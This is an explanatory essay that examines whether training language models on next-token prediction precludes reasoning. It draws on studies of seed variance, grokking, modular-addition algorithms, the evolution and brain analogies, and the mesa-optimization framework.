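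Ku and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Thomas McCoy and others that began with an analysis of next-token prediction. Because this task depends on the probabilities of token sequences, the researchers predicted that language models would do better when the correct answer was common text than when it was rare, even in tasks where probability ought to make no difference. When they asked GPT-4 to count the letters in a list, it was correct 97 per cent of the time if the answer was 30 and 17 per cent of the time if it was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often. When GPT-4 had to decode a message in a simple cipher, its accuracy was 51 per cent if the message was a likely sentence and 13 per cent if it was an unlikely sequence of words. The researchers call such traces of the training task "embers of autoregression".

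These figures are evidence against reasoning in those cases. Someone who really counts a list doesn't lose the ability at 29, so something other than the count must have influenced GPT-4's answer. The training task gave researchers a reason to look for this effect, but it took an experiment to find it and measure its size. The training task also doesn't settle whether models newer than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, show the same effect.

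A trace of the training task in a model's behavior also does not show that a capacity is missing altogether. People are more likely to accept an argument as logically valid if they already believe its conclusion, although validity does not depend on belief. Ku and colleagues report that language models show the same bias. Psychologists do not conclude from this bias that people cannot reason. They distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what a person does on a given occasion, and try to find out when the ability fails to show.

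The weaker argument is easiest to state in terms of odds. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a model uses a general procedure, once some evidence is in, are the earlier odds multiplied by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | general procedure) / P(evidence | no general procedure)

The training task can justify initial doubt that a model reasons, but evidence about the trained model can outweigh that doubt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sceptic puts the odds that a model has a general procedure for multiplication at 1 to 9, because so much ordinary text can be predicted from familiar phrases. The model then answers "7 × 8 =" correctly. A model that had only stored the phrase would do so too, so the odds stay about the same. Next, the sceptic draws some pairs of long numbers at random, and the model multiplies them all correctly. If a model with a general procedure would do this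 with probability 0.9, and a model without one with probability 0.05, the result is 18 times as likely with the procedure as without it, and the odds become 2 to 1 in favour.

A model's history is sometimes stronger evidence than this. Grzankowski and colleagues single out reports of conscious experience. Human writing is full of first-person descriptions of pain, joy and the taste of coffee, and a network that has learned to predict such writing will produce similar descriptions whether or not it experiences anything. They think that training is plausibly a complete explanation of these reports, and that it competes with the explanation that the model is conscious. A report that would have appeared in either case gives us little reason to believe it. This removes one reason for thinking that the model has experiences, though it does not prove that it has none.

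Training can explain away an output if the training text could have supplied it without the model having the relevant capacity. This is why it explains away a report of pain, which a model can copy without feeling any, but not a correct proof that the model couldn't have copied. Likewise, if a benchmark question appears in the training data with its answer, the model may have copied the answer instead of working it out. But a model can't copy the product of two long numbers that nobody has multiplied before, so it has to get the product some other way. A chatbot's remark that it thought hard about a multiplication is poor evidence that it did, because people often write such things.

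## Do the comparisons with evolution and the human brain hold?

Evolution selected our ancestors for survival and reproduction, yet people can do algebra. Critics of the argument from the objective often use this comparison because evolution seems to have produced an ability it did not select for. Others compare language models with the brain, which, according to one influential theory, also learns by predicting what comes next. Scott Alexander combined the two comparisons in his February 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten.

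### Alexander's levels

Alexander begins with what shaped each learner. Evolution shaped the human genome, but the genome can't contain your mother's face or the vocabulary of your native language, and he thinks it is too small to use space on instructions for walking. Rough arithmetic supports him. The genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, or about 750 megabytes, while a brain has something like a hundred trillion connections. So evolution gave us ways to learn from experience.

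| Level | Humans | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution favours genomes that help their carriers survive and reproduce. | Companies design models that make a profit. |
| Learning process | The brain predicts the next sense datum and adjusts its connections. | Training adjusts the weights to predict the next token. |
| What learning builds | People have a model of the world and think with it. | The network probably has a model of the world too. |
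| Underlying machinery | Neurons encode information in ways nobody notices by introspection. | Weights encode information in equally strange ways. |

In Alexander's example, the best way to predict a tiger's roar and pounce is to know things about tigers. A child learns addition partly because knowing addition is the only way to predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", though Alexander admits that this is an oversimplification. A person doing a sum just carries the one, without thinking about reproduction or feeling that they are predicting anything. Alexander concludes that a language model's internal processes need not look like guessing the next token either.

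The "probably" in the third row matters because Alexander's only detailed evidence about the inside of a model is an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts line breaks, a task very different from algebra. He also admits that the popular version of his analogy is "slightly off". It compares evolution to next-token prediction, but in his own scheme evolution corresponds to the company, and next-token prediction corresponds to the brain's prediction of sense data. He keeps the popular version because it is easier to teach.

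### Organisms carry out adaptations

This analogy draws on an older idea from evolutionary psychology, which Alexander also cites, that organisms are adaptation-executors, not fitness maximizers. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped its carriers reproduce. A taste for sugar, for example, was useful when sweet food mostly meant ripe fruit. People still have that taste in a shop full of sweets because they inherited the taste, not a method for calculating how each meal will affect their number of descendants. Alexander's example is a monk who takes a vow of celibacy even though evolution shaped his brain for reproduction.

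*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) draws a similar distinction for machine learning between a system's "purpose", which is what its designers or its training optimised it to do, and its "goal", which is what the system itself optimises for, if anything. A bottle cap has a purpose, because its designer looked for a shape that would keep water in, but it has no goal, because the cap itself doesn't optimise for anything.

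Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer, and the network it produces may be one too, in which case they call the network a mesa-optimizer. They call the criterion used in training the base objective, and the criterion the mesa-optimizer itself uses the mesa-objective.

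They illustrate the difference with an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. Two objectives fit its training equally well:

O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, and 0 otherwise

O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, and 0 otherwise

An agent that pursues doors and one that pursues red things get the same training scores. They behave differently only in a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. By then the base objective no longer affects the agent's actions, which depend only on what the trained network computes.

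The distinction undermines the inference from "training scored the model on predicting the next token" to "the model is only trying to predict the next token". A language model might have some other goal, or none. Hubinger and colleagues stress that a mesa-objective need not exist and say the conditions that produce mesa-optimizers are "very poorly understood". Their framework is therefore not evidence that any particular language model plans or reasons. Reasoning also does not require a goal of this kind. A network could meet the working definition of reasoning by multiplying two long numbers step by step, without searching for anything.

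### Selection on genomes and gradient descent on weights

Hubinger and colleagues also use the evolution analogy, but a footnote warns that they don't expect it to survive "intense scrutiny". The two processes do differ a good deal. Natural selection works on a population. Mutations arise without regard to what would be useful, and the variants whose carriers leave more offspring become more common. In the simplest model:

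new share of a variant = old share × (its fitness / average fitness)

Gradient descent usually adjusts a single network, calculating which small changes would improve it. Natural selection changes how common variants are in a population, without calculating which mutation would be better still. For example, suppose that half of a population carries a variant and leaves three offspring on average, while the other half leaves one. The population average is two, so the variant's share rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in a generation.

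The two processes also change different things. Evolution changes the genome, which guides the growth of a brain that then has to learn, whereas gradient descent changes the same weights that later produce the answers. Algebra lessons work only because evolution produced brains that can follow them, and the criterion of reproduction includes neither algebra nor the ability to learn it. This answers the possible objection that evolution never produced algebra because people learn it from teachers.

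These differences make evolution a poor guide to what gradient descent is likely to find. Evolution selects for reproduction in an open-ended world, which can favour abilities that never show up in text. Gradient descent can fit details of text that would never have affected anyone's survival.

Grzankowski and colleagues claim a closer link to natural selection in their 2024 paper on the "just next token" view. They describe a simple learner that picks responses at random in proportion to their weights and increases a response's weight whenever it is rewarded. If we treat the weights as shares of a population and the rewards as fitness, this is a model of natural selection. The mathematical connection is real, but next-token pre-training raises the probability of the true next token regardless of what the model would have picked. Their learner is closer to the later stages of training, when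 a model tries out answers and receives rewards.

### The gene's-eye view

Besides arguing that later training changes a model's function, Grzankowski and colleagues compare the "just next token" view with the gene's-eye view of evolution, which holds that natural selection acts only on genes. George Williams set out the gene's-eye view in 1966, and Richard Dawkins popularised it in 1976. Grzankowski and colleagues suspect that both views appeal to people because explaining how something is put together piece by piece seems to explain everything about it.

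Their main example against the gene's-eye view is selfish genetic elements, which make as many copies of themselves as they can, often disrupting the genome's ability to make proteins. A biologist has to consider selection on both the element and the whole genome to understand what happens. They also draw on the philosopher David Hull's distinction between replicators, the units that organisms copy and pass on, and interactors, the units whose interactions with the world determine which replicators get copied.

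In the comparison with evolution, tokens correspond to replicators, and sentences and paragraphs correspond to interactors. Token-by-token generation explains how a paragraph is produced, but not why a pronoun in the last sentence fits a name in the first, or why the paragraph answers the question. To explain those things, we need to know what the model has learned about the relations among many tokens. The label "next-token predictor" is too general to explain them, just as it was for the baseball and baking models.

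The biology adds less to this argument than it seems to. Selfish genetic elements are a problem for the gene's-eye view because selection at one level can work against selection at another. Pre-training has no such conflict, since one loss scores every prediction and no token can spread in a way that harms its sentence. The point about explanation is sound without the analogy, but it concerns linguistic structure. Grzankowski and colleagues claim only that models have learned syntax and possibly some semantics.

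### Is the brain a next-token predictor?

Alexander's closer comparison depends on predictive processing. *Neural mechanisms of predictive processing* (Aizenbud, Audette and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a broad family of theories in which the brain uses an internal model of its environment to predict its inputs. In the best-known version, hierarchical predictive coding, each level of a sensory system receives a prediction from the level above and compares it with the signal from below. The difference, called the prediction error, passes upward. It quickly changes the brain's estimate of its surroundings and more slowly changes the connections between neurons. The slower effect resembles how the next-token loss changes a network's weights.

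Neuroscientists take these theories seriously but have not established the strong form Alexander uses, in which prediction organises the whole brain. According to the review by Aizenbud and colleagues, which more than 50 scientists worked on, researchers are still searching for the cells that make predictions and compute errors. One of the review's organisers writes in The Transmitter's *A community-designed experiment tests open questions in predictive processing* that prediction may be a fundamental capability of the cortex, but he thinks it probably comes from several interacting mechanisms, a "bag of models", rather than a single process.

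Neurons respond less to a stimulus that keeps repeating, which is called adaptation. A strong response to something new might therefore signal a prediction error, or it might come from neurons that have not yet adapted. Westerberg, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptation, not prediction, drives neuronal spiking responses in mammalian sensory cortex*, used a design that separates the two. If an animal sees the sequence A, A, A, B many times, it can predict the B even though it differs from the stimulus before it. If the sequence then ends with a fourth A instead, that A is a repeat but violates the prediction.

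A later version of the study, *Hierarchical substrates of prediction in visual cortical spiking*, describes recordings from mice and primates. The unpredicted repeats produced responses only in higher-order areas, not in the early and middle stages of sensory cortex. The predictable changes, which the brain should have learned to anticipate, dominated the responses of more than half the neurons. Neither result fits many existing models.

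Other evidence is more favourable to the comparison with the brain. The study *Auditory cortex neurons that encode negative prediction errors respond to omissions* examined how neurons respond when an expected sound fails to arrive. Some responded to the silence even though there was no sound to drive them directly, so brains evidently do make predictions. This does not settle whether prediction is the main way they learn. One reader in the discussion at Astral Codex Ten objected that it is better described as "a tool the brain uses sometimes", alongside other forms of learning.

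Another reader pointed out that a person who wanted only to predict their sensations could live in a dark room and eat plain oatmeal. Most people would hate this, which suggests that good prediction is not the brain's only goal. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators have a broader theory, active inference, in which the brain also reduces prediction error by acting on the world to make its predictions come true. This theory covers far more behaviour, but *Prediction in action*, a review that defends it, acknowledges frequent complaints that it is hard to derive falsifiable predictions from it.

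Even if the strong theory is true, learning by prediction would be compatible with human reasoning but not enough to explain it. The mice in these experiments would presumably learn by prediction too, and they cannot do algebra.

### Does it matter that the data are text?

During pre-training, a language model cannot affect what it sees next. As a reader at Astral Codex Ten put it, the model cannot output "look up" and have its next input change to match. A child who pushes a block sees what the push did, and can separate causes from coincidences much as an experimenter does. This gives the child an advantage in learning how objects behave, but it matters less for learning formal logic, where content is irrelevant.

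Text is also second-hand. In a reply that is evidently his, Alexander compares vision to a grid of coloured pixels and asks why the grid should count as real experience if a string of text does not. A reader answered that light from the object causes the pattern on the retina, whereas a written description has been compressed far more in being put into language. This difference is large, but it doesn't always favour the senses. Text includes arguments with their steps written out, which the sight of an object does not, so text may be a better source than sense data for learning to reason.

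Nicaraguan Sign Language was created by people who had never encountered a grammatical language. One reader raised this as an objection, arguing that a model whose training data contained no grammatical language would not produce any. Alexander replied that the people had enough data from their other senses to make up for the lack of language. The reader knew of nobody who had tried the experiment, but the prediction is plausible, since adding grammar to ungrammatical text would raise the model's loss. People seem to bring something to the task that next-token prediction lacks, perhaps built-in structure or a wish to communicate. This is a serious flaw in the claim that humans and language models learn in the same way, but it does not show that language models cannot learn to reason, because their training text is full of reasoning.

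### What the evolution example can settle

The argument from the objective rests on the unstated premise that a system acquires only the capacities its training task specifies. One exception is enough to refute that premise. The grammar that language models learn is an exception, and so is human reasoning, however much evolution differs from gradient descent. Hubinger and colleagues claim little more than this when they call the analogy with evolution "to some extent, an existence proof". The refutation doesn't depend on whether the predictive processing theory of the brain is true.

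But the analogy cannot show that any language model reasons. Evolution also selected dandelions for reproduction, and they grow toward the light and scatter their seeds without reasoning. If all we knew about an organism was that its ancestors had been selected for reproduction, we could not tell whether it could reason.

One reader at Astral Codex Ten, who is 90 per cent confident that language models don't think, made a similar point with parrots. The reader argued that humans and parrots can both talk, but the ability evolved differently in each, so it would be foolish to hope that a sufficiently clever parrot would give a heartfelt wedding speech. This is a fair warning against judging by output alone, but it leaves open whether language models are limited in the way parrots are. We know what parrots can and cannot do with words because people have studied them, and we could not have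 worked it out from the criterion by which evolution selected them.

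## Can the same training task produce different solutions?

Suppose a training task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible problems. One program stores all 10,000 answers in a table. To solve 47 + 38, it looks up row 47 and column 38 and prints 85. Another program uses the carrying procedure that children learn at school. It adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds it to 4 and 3 to get 8. Both programs answer all 10,000 problems correctly, so any score based on those answers is the same for both. But if the problem is 123 + 456, the second program still gets the right answer, 579, while the first has no entry for it.

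More than one computation therefore achieves the best possible score on this task. The carrying procedure and the table both do, as does a program that carries correctly for numbers below 100 and answers "7" to everything else. We cannot tell from a perfect score whether a system meets the working definition of reasoning, because the carrying procedure meets it and the table does not.

Two programs can compute differently and still always give the same answers. A program could add 47 and 38 by starting at 47 and counting up 38 times. This is slower than carrying, but it also gives 579 for 123 + 456. An examiner can tell the table from the carrying procedure by setting a problem outside the table, but has to look inside the program or time it to tell counting from carrying. Experiments on neural networks have found both kinds of difference.

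### One hundred versions of BERT

BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, is pre-trained mainly to fill in hidden words, not to predict the next one. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the same pre-trained BERT further, or fine-tuned it, 100 separate times to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Every run used the same examples, from a dataset called MNLI. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

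On new examples of the same kind, all 100 versions scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and pairs of versions gave the same answer 93.1 per cent of the time on average. McCoy and his co-authors then used a test called HANS, which targets shortcuts a model might have learned. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This fails on "the doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On examples that swapped subject and object like this, the versions' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

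Every run used the same task, architecture and examples, so these cannot explain this range. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the more successful versions used syntax, while the others treated a sentence much like an unordered collection of words. It also cites a 2022 study that found the two groups in separate basins of the loss. If each setting of the weights is a point on a map and its loss is the height of the ground, the groups ended up in different valleys. The weaker versions had apparently reached a different solution, rather than just a less finished form of the better one.

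Even the best score on HANS, 66.2 per cent, is weak evidence of a grasp of grammar, since guessing gives 50 per cent. Performance was reasonably consistent on five of the test's six main categories, but it varied more on the sixth, and the MNLI scores did not reveal this. Someone who had trained BERT only once could easily have attributed a chance result of that run to the training task.

### The size of the initial weights

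Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, found that the typical size of a transformer's random starting weights influences its solution more systematically than luck does. They varied this size in models that read a number followed by two instructions, among other tokens to ignore. Instruction 1 meant "add 5", instruction 2 "add 1", instruction 3 "subtract 2" and instruction 4 "subtract 8", so 50 followed by "1, 2" gives 56.

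Zhang and colleagues trained the models on correct results for 14 of the 16 ordered pairs of instructions. For "3, 4" they taught a wrong result, subtracting 6 in total instead of 10, and they left out "4, 3". Given 50 followed by "4, 3", a model that has learned what each instruction does should answer 40, because 50 − 8 − 2 = 40, while a model that treats "4, 3" as equivalent to "3, 4" should answer 44, because 50 − 6 = 44.

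Models with small initial weights tended to give answers like 40, and models with larger ones gave answers like 44. When the initial weights were larger still, deep models did poorly even on pairs of instructions they had seen in training. The researchers found a similar trend with the GPT-2 architecture.

Zhang and colleagues also examined how two-layer models computed their answers. In the models that answered 40, the first layer combined the number with each instruction separately, and the second layer brought the results together. In the models that answered 44, the first layer merged the two instructions, which gave "3, 4" and "4, 3" nearly the same vector. They explain the difference by complexity. Handling the instructions separately requires learning only four instructions, while merging them requires learning ten combinations, four with an instruction repeated and six with two different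 ones. A model with small initial weights starts out simple and becomes more complex during training, so it tends to learn the simpler method.

Zhang and colleagues call the first solution "reasoning-based" and the second "memory-based", which overstates the contrast. The second solution also follows a general rule, that swapping the instructions leaves the answer unchanged. The training data support this rule, since the order made no difference in every other pair (adding 5 and then 1 is the same as adding 1 and then 5). But the models that followed it had to memorise the results for each combination and number, whereas the others had learned what each instruction does.

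The amount of data mattered too. On PrOntoQA, a set of artificial multi-step logic problems, models with large initial weights memorised small training sets and did poorly on new problems. With more data, they did better on new problems and even learned faster, presumably because they could no longer memorise everything. But these models also had less weight decay, which steadily pulls weights toward zero during training, so comparing them with the models that had small initial weights can't separate the effect of initial weight size from that of weight decay.

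### From stored answers to a general method

A network's solution can also change long after the network has learned to answer every training example correctly. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 is 1. In their main experiment, the clock had 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, and they trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

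The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest, much as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that the network had learned. It places each number on a circle and adds angles. On the simplest such circle, each hour takes up 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees. To add 100 and 50, the network would combine angles of 318.6 and 159.3 degrees to get 477.9. Subtracting a full turn leaves 117.9 degrees, which is the position of 37, and 150 − 113 is indeed 37. The network represents angles by their sines and cosines, so it uses identities from school trigonometry:

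cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

score(c) = Σ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), where wₖ = 2πk/113

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the correct c gets the highest score. The sum runs over several circles with different spacings, labelled by k. The circle with k = 1 would be of little use alone, because 36 and 38 would score about 0.998 there, against 1 for the correct 37. The main network used five circles, including k = 52, where neighbouring numbers are about 166 degrees apart, so 36 and 38 score about −0.97.

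When the researchers removed the components for these five circles, the network's performance fell to chance. Removing the other 95 per cent of the frequencies improved performance slightly. These results are much better evidence that the network uses this method than the test score alone.

The same analysis let them follow the method as it formed. The network first memorised the training pairs. It then gradually built the circular method while keeping the stored answers, and accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Finally, weight decay removed the stored answers, and accuracy on new pairs jumped. The networks in their experiments did not generalise in this way without such pressure on the weights, though others have argued that grokking can occur without it. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) summarises one explanation, by Varma and others, for why the general method replaces memorisation.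 The general method produces higher scores with the same total size of weights, so weight decay favours it.

Early in training, the network had memorised its answers. Later it computed them with a general method, although the task, the architecture and the data had not changed. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as a "transition from rote memorization to principled understanding". "Principled" is fair, since the method works on pairs that the network never saw. But the method generalises only within clock arithmetic on numbers up to 112. The network has no input for larger numbers, so it could not attempt 123 + 456.

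### Two ways to add on a clock

Other networks solve modular addition differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied addition on a clock with 59 hours and called the method Nanda and colleagues found the Clock algorithm. Clock has to multiply sines and cosines from the two inputs, which attention makes possible. Zhong and colleagues also trained a transformer whose attention gave every position the same fixed weight, and it learned a different method, which they called Pizza.

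Pizza also puts the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 both come to 4, and both midpoints lie on the line that runs from 2 through the centre to 8. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can find the sum by finding the line nearest the midpoint, as if finding a slice of pizza. The method fails when the numbers are directly opposite each other, such as 5 and 11, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line.

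This weakness shows up in the scores that the two methods give to an answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite. In the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. The network compensates for the near-zero factor by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one need not be opposite on another. Its accuracy was 32.8 per cent with one circle, 91.4 per cent with three, and 100 per cent with the complete network.

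Architecture strongly influenced which method appeared. As the researchers turned attention up from fixed to normal, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, with wider networks switching at a higher attention setting. Some appeared to mix the two. But Clock and Pizza cover only the networks that arrange numbers in circles. Among transformers with perfect accuracy on the test pairs, 34 per cent of those with one layer did this, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Most of the successful networks therefore used other methods, which the researchers did not analyse in detail.

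McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, reply that Clock and Pizza are two versions of a single algorithm. They base it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In their account, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of likely candidates, and the network finds the candidate that the sets share. The match to the theorem is only approximate, because the sets have no sharp boundaries. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) supports the idea of a common structure and shows that the geometry behind Pizza is a flattened version of a fuller one, though it too covers only modular addition.

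Both sides can be right, because whether two procedures count as the same depends on how much detail we include. Two people who search a library shelf by shelf use the same method if we ignore that one starts on the left and the other on the right. For the question of reasoning, this dispute matters less than the difference between either algorithm and a lookup table, because Clock and Pizza both reach the sum through intermediate results and work on new pairs.

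### Equal loss, unequal usefulness

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, tested whether measuring the loss precisely enough would reveal the better solution. They used models that fill in a hidden token, as BERT does. They generated text from an artificial grammar, so they knew the true probability of every token and could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They then trained a simple classifier on the vectors inside each model to identify grammatical categories that the text does not state. In tasks A and B, these categories came from different positions in the sentence's grammatical structure.

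| Model | Pre-training loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Transformer with training meant to spoil later performance | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the best loss and the worst accuracy on both tasks. It is an idealised model that outputs exactly the right probabilities, but the classifier did better with the vectors a normal transformer computes internally, even though that transformer's probabilities were slightly worse. In practice, nobody would train a model to perform badly on later tasks, so the middle row proves only that such a solution exists. Normal models also kept improving on the later tasks after their loss had levelled off, and larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss.

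Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training finds the more useful solutions because they are flatter, meaning that small changes to their weights raise the loss less. They prove, under some mathematical assumptions, that gradient descent on random batches of text drifts toward flatter solutions among those with equal loss. Their example uses strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model can predict a hidden bracket perfectly either by counting how many of each kind remain or by memorising the strings with a large set of random features. In their simplified one-layer transformer, the flattest solution is the one that counts, and it also works on strings whose brackets don't balance.

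The algorithm can therefore favour a general procedure that the loss does not require. This gives some support to the idea that language models may reason, but the proof covers a very simple model, and the experiments used simplified text, where a model can get close to the lowest possible loss. Large models trained on real text are not known to get that close.

### Scoring the whole text or only the answer

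In *Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction Training*, Lin, Zhang and Xu (2025) compared two training tasks on the same reasoning problems. They trained GPT-2 models with 125 million weights from scratch, some with the usual next-token loss on the whole text, including the question, and others with a loss only on the answer. Training only on the answer seems better suited to teaching reasoning. In "47 + 38 = 85", for example, the 47 doesn't help to predict the 38, so training a model to predict the 38 seems wasteful.

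The results were the opposite. On PrOntoQA, where guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy, the models trained with the next-token loss learned more slowly but eventually reached 100 per cent, while those trained with the answer-only loss stalled at about 80 per cent. On single-step questions absent from the training set, the next-token models reached nearly 100 per cent and the answer-only models about 70 per cent. Both struggled with unseen questions that needed two steps.

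Lin and his co-authors also put 1,000 or 2,000 wrong answers, each off by 50, into a large training set of additions. The models trained with the answer-only loss memorised the errors faster, and the others were more accurate on correct sums from the same range. The researchers think the unpredictable parts of the text act as noise, which makes memorising harder and leads training to flatter solutions. Their measurements support this clearly on one simple task and less clearly on others.

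In these experiments, next-token prediction produced more general solutions than a task that rewarded only right answers, although the sceptic's argument treats next-token prediction as the obstacle to reasoning. The finding is narrow because the models were small and every training text was a reasoning problem, unlike most of the internet. When Lin and his co-authors started from a GPT-2 that already had ordinary pre-training, the next-token loss had almost no advantage, and the answer-only loss taught the model much faster.

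### Can different tasks lead to similar solutions?

Masked diffusion tests whether different training tasks can produce the same solution. Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained a model called LLaDA to restore a random share of tokens hidden anywhere in a text. To write an answer, LLaDA starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several rounds, in no fixed order. With 8 billion weights, it performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA 3, a next-token model of the same size, on a range of tests, including mathematics.

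LLaDA did not have the clear advantage we would expect if next-token prediction prevented a model from reasoning. The training task did affect performance, though. LLaDA did better than OpenAI's GPT-4o at supplying the line before a given line of a poem, which is the direction that next-token training neglects. Yet similar scores don't prove that two models compute their answers in similar ways, as the 100 versions of BERT showed. The two training tasks are also more alike than their names suggest, because both reward a model for giving high probability to real text.

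Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola make the much broader claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks trained on different tasks, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared representation of the world. In one test, they used captioned pictures to check whether the pictures a vision model represents as close neighbours have captions that a language model also represents as close neighbours. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. But the highest match was about 0.16, where 1 is complete agreement, and they leave open whether this counts as strong or weak alignment.

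In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) object that common measures of similarity rise with network size, whatever the networks have learned. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The agreement about which items are close neighbours remained, so the results still support a weaker version of the hypothesis.

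We would learn little about reasoning even from the strong version, because it concerns which things a network represents as similar, not what it does with those representations. For example, Clock and Pizza both represent numbers as points on a circle but add them in different ways.

### Do the results hold for large models?

Training a large language model 100 times would cost too much, so the evidence on larger models comes from fewer runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) studied 50 pre-training runs of next-token models with 14 million to 410 million weights, ten for each of five sizes. The random seed, a number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, differed from run to run. Most runs followed a very similar course, but a few were outliers. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) also found striking similarities in the large-scale internal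 structure of four language models trained with different seeds.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models from different runs. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)),

where p and q are the probabilities that two models give to a token x. It is zero only if the models agree completely. Early in training the models quickly became more alike, then they diverged sharply. Larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest never did. Agreement was also better on frequent words and on function words such as "the" than on rare words and those that carry most of the content.

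Grammar results are also fairly stable across seeds. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 configurations, using a learning score from 0 to 1. The gap between the best and worst seeds averaged 0.061 and was at most 0.160 in nine out of ten cases.

These findings suggest that luck matters less in pre-training than the BERT result implies. Ordinary text contains very many examples of common grammar, which leaves less room for solutions that handle it differently. For arithmetic, the range of problems in the data matters too. A table for pairs of two-digit numbers is small, but one for all pairs of numbers with up to ten digits would need 10^20 entries, too many for any language model to hold. If the training text includes enough long sums, a model can predict them well only by finding some regularity, but a table will do almost as well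 if most of the sums are short.

Models that predict text about equally well can still differ greatly in their accuracy on benchmarks. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes training models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of real text. Their benchmark accuracy varied greatly between seeds, even when the data came in the same order and only the initial weights differed. Their success at predicting text was relatively stable. These models are small and lightly trained by current standards, and longer training might reduce the variation. But a developer who trains a large model only once cannot directly tell how much of its performance on a reasoning test came from the seed rather than from the training task and data.

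## Does predicting text well require reasoning?

Some of the people who built language models argue instead that a model must understand what a text is about to predict it well enough. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known example in a March 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia (transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). He described a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together to reveal the criminal, and the next word is the criminal's name. Sutskever says a model has to understand more and more of the story to predict that word better and better.

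Huang said that the guess takes "a fair amount of reasoning". Sutskever was more careful, answering that reasoning isn't a well-defined concept, that the networks' reasoning still lagged behind their other abilities, and that it remained to be seen how far the basic network would go.

A predictor can narrow down the culprit's name without reasoning about the clues. Suppose the novel has eight suspects. Guessing at random gives the right name a probability of 1/8, which is a loss of 3 bits. But classical detective novels follow a remarkably consistent pattern, according to *Modeling Fair Play in Detective Stories* (2025), and writers have published lists of rules for them. A predictor that has learned these conventions might rule out the obvious suspect and the characters who appear too late, leaving two suspects and a loss of 1 bit. Working through the clues and reaching 90 per cent confidence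 in the right name reduces the loss to about 0.15 bits. In this invented case, the conventions reduce the loss by 2 bits and deduction reduces it by less than 1, but Sutskever's argument depends on that remaining improvement.

### The last bits

The writer Gwern gives a fuller version in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay prompted by GPT-3. The essay tracks a network's loss per character of text during training. Before the network has learned anything, the loss is 8 bits. Learning how often each letter and space occurs brings it down to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. The loss falls below 3 bits once the network has learned which words tend to appear together, and at around 2 bits its sentences start to make sense.

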